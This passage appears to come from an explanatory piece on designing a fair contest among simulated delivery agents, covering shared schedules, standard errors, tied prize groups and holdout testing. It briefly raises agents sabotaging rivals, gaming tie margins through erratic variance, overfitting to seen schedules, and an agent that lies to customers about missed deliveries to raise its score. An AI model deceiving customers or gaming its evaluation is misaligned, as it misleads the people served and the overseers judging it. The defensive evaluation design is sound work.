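| Run all the agents on the same schedule in each episode | Luck with the weather and traffic | Private luck, and agents that react differently to the same event |
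| Draw a new schedule for every episode | Agents that suit only a few particular days | Conditions the simulator can't produce |
| Give each agent its own copy of the city | Sabotage | How the agents would behave in a shared city |
| Average each agent's difference from the reference agent | Drift of the pool between one contest and the next | A reference agent that goes out of date |
| Pay agents equally if the results can't separate them | Large prizes for small amounts of luck | A sudden drop in pay at the edge of each group |
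| Test the chosen agent on unseen schedules | An inflated winning score, and tuning to the first 200 schedules | A test the company can use only once |

With the same variances as before, the difference between two agents on the same schedule has a variance of 50. Over 200 schedules, the average difference has a standard error of √(50/200) = 0.5 parcels. The eight agents form 28 pairs, and a margin of about 1.6 parcels covers the error in all 28 comparisons at once with at least 95% probability. If each agent had its own schedules, the margin would be about 3.5 parcels.

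Suppose the company uses the robust prizes for eight agents, and agents in the same group equally split the prizes for their places.

| Agent | Average lead over the reference agent | Group | Share of the prize money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6.1 | First | 25.6% |
| 2 | +5.4 | First | 25.6% |
| 3 | +4.9 | First | 25.6% |
| 4 | +4.1 | Second | 8.6% |
| 5 | +2.8 | Second | 8.6% |
| 6 | +0.9 | Third | 3.1% |
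| 7 | −0.4 | Third | 3.1% |
| 8 | −2.5 | Fourth | 0% |

The first group contains every agent within 1.6 parcels of the leader. The best agent outside it starts the next group, and so on. Without the groups, agent 1 would get 51.1% and agent 2 only 12.8% for a gap of 0.7 parcels. Yet two equally skilled agents would finish at least that far apart about 16% of the time.

The groups don't remove every unfair result. Agent 4 is only 0.8 parcels behind agent 3, too small a gap to show which is better, but gets a third as much. A company that can set payments at any amount could avoid this by paying in proportion to the average lead. Groups are more useful when the reward can't be divided, such as a place in the final test.

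The margin also makes small differences between agents hard to detect. The results will separate two agents about 81% of the time if one is truly 2 parcels better, but only about 13% of the time if it is 1 parcel better.

Rewarding tied agents equally could encourage erratic behaviour if the company calculated a separate margin for each pair of agents. An agent whose private noise had a variance of 2,500 would have a margin of about 11 parcels against the leader, so it could be 10 parcels worse and still count as tied. The company should therefore announce a maximum variance in advance and exclude any agent that exceeds it from the first group.

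Before the final test, the company should choose one agent from the first group for a reason other than its score, such as its running cost. It then runs that agent and the reference agent on 200 new schedules and uses the new average to estimate the agent's lead. If all eight agents were equally skilled, luck would make the leader's first average about 0.5 parcels too high. Testing all three agents in the group and choosing the highest scorer again would bring back about 0.3 parcels of this error. During development, the company can publish only the groups, which gives developers less information to tune against, as the Ladder does.

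A drop of more than about 1.4 parcels between the two averages would be larger than chance usually produces. It would suggest that the developers had tuned the agent to the first set of schedules, perhaps after seeing them in an earlier round.

Two hundred episodes are enough to compare averages but too few to rule out rare accidents. A failure that happens on 1% of days has about a 13% chance of never appearing in 200 episodes. The number of parcels also doesn't reflect anything the company forgot to measure, so an agent that delivers more by lying to customers about missed deliveries could pass every step.
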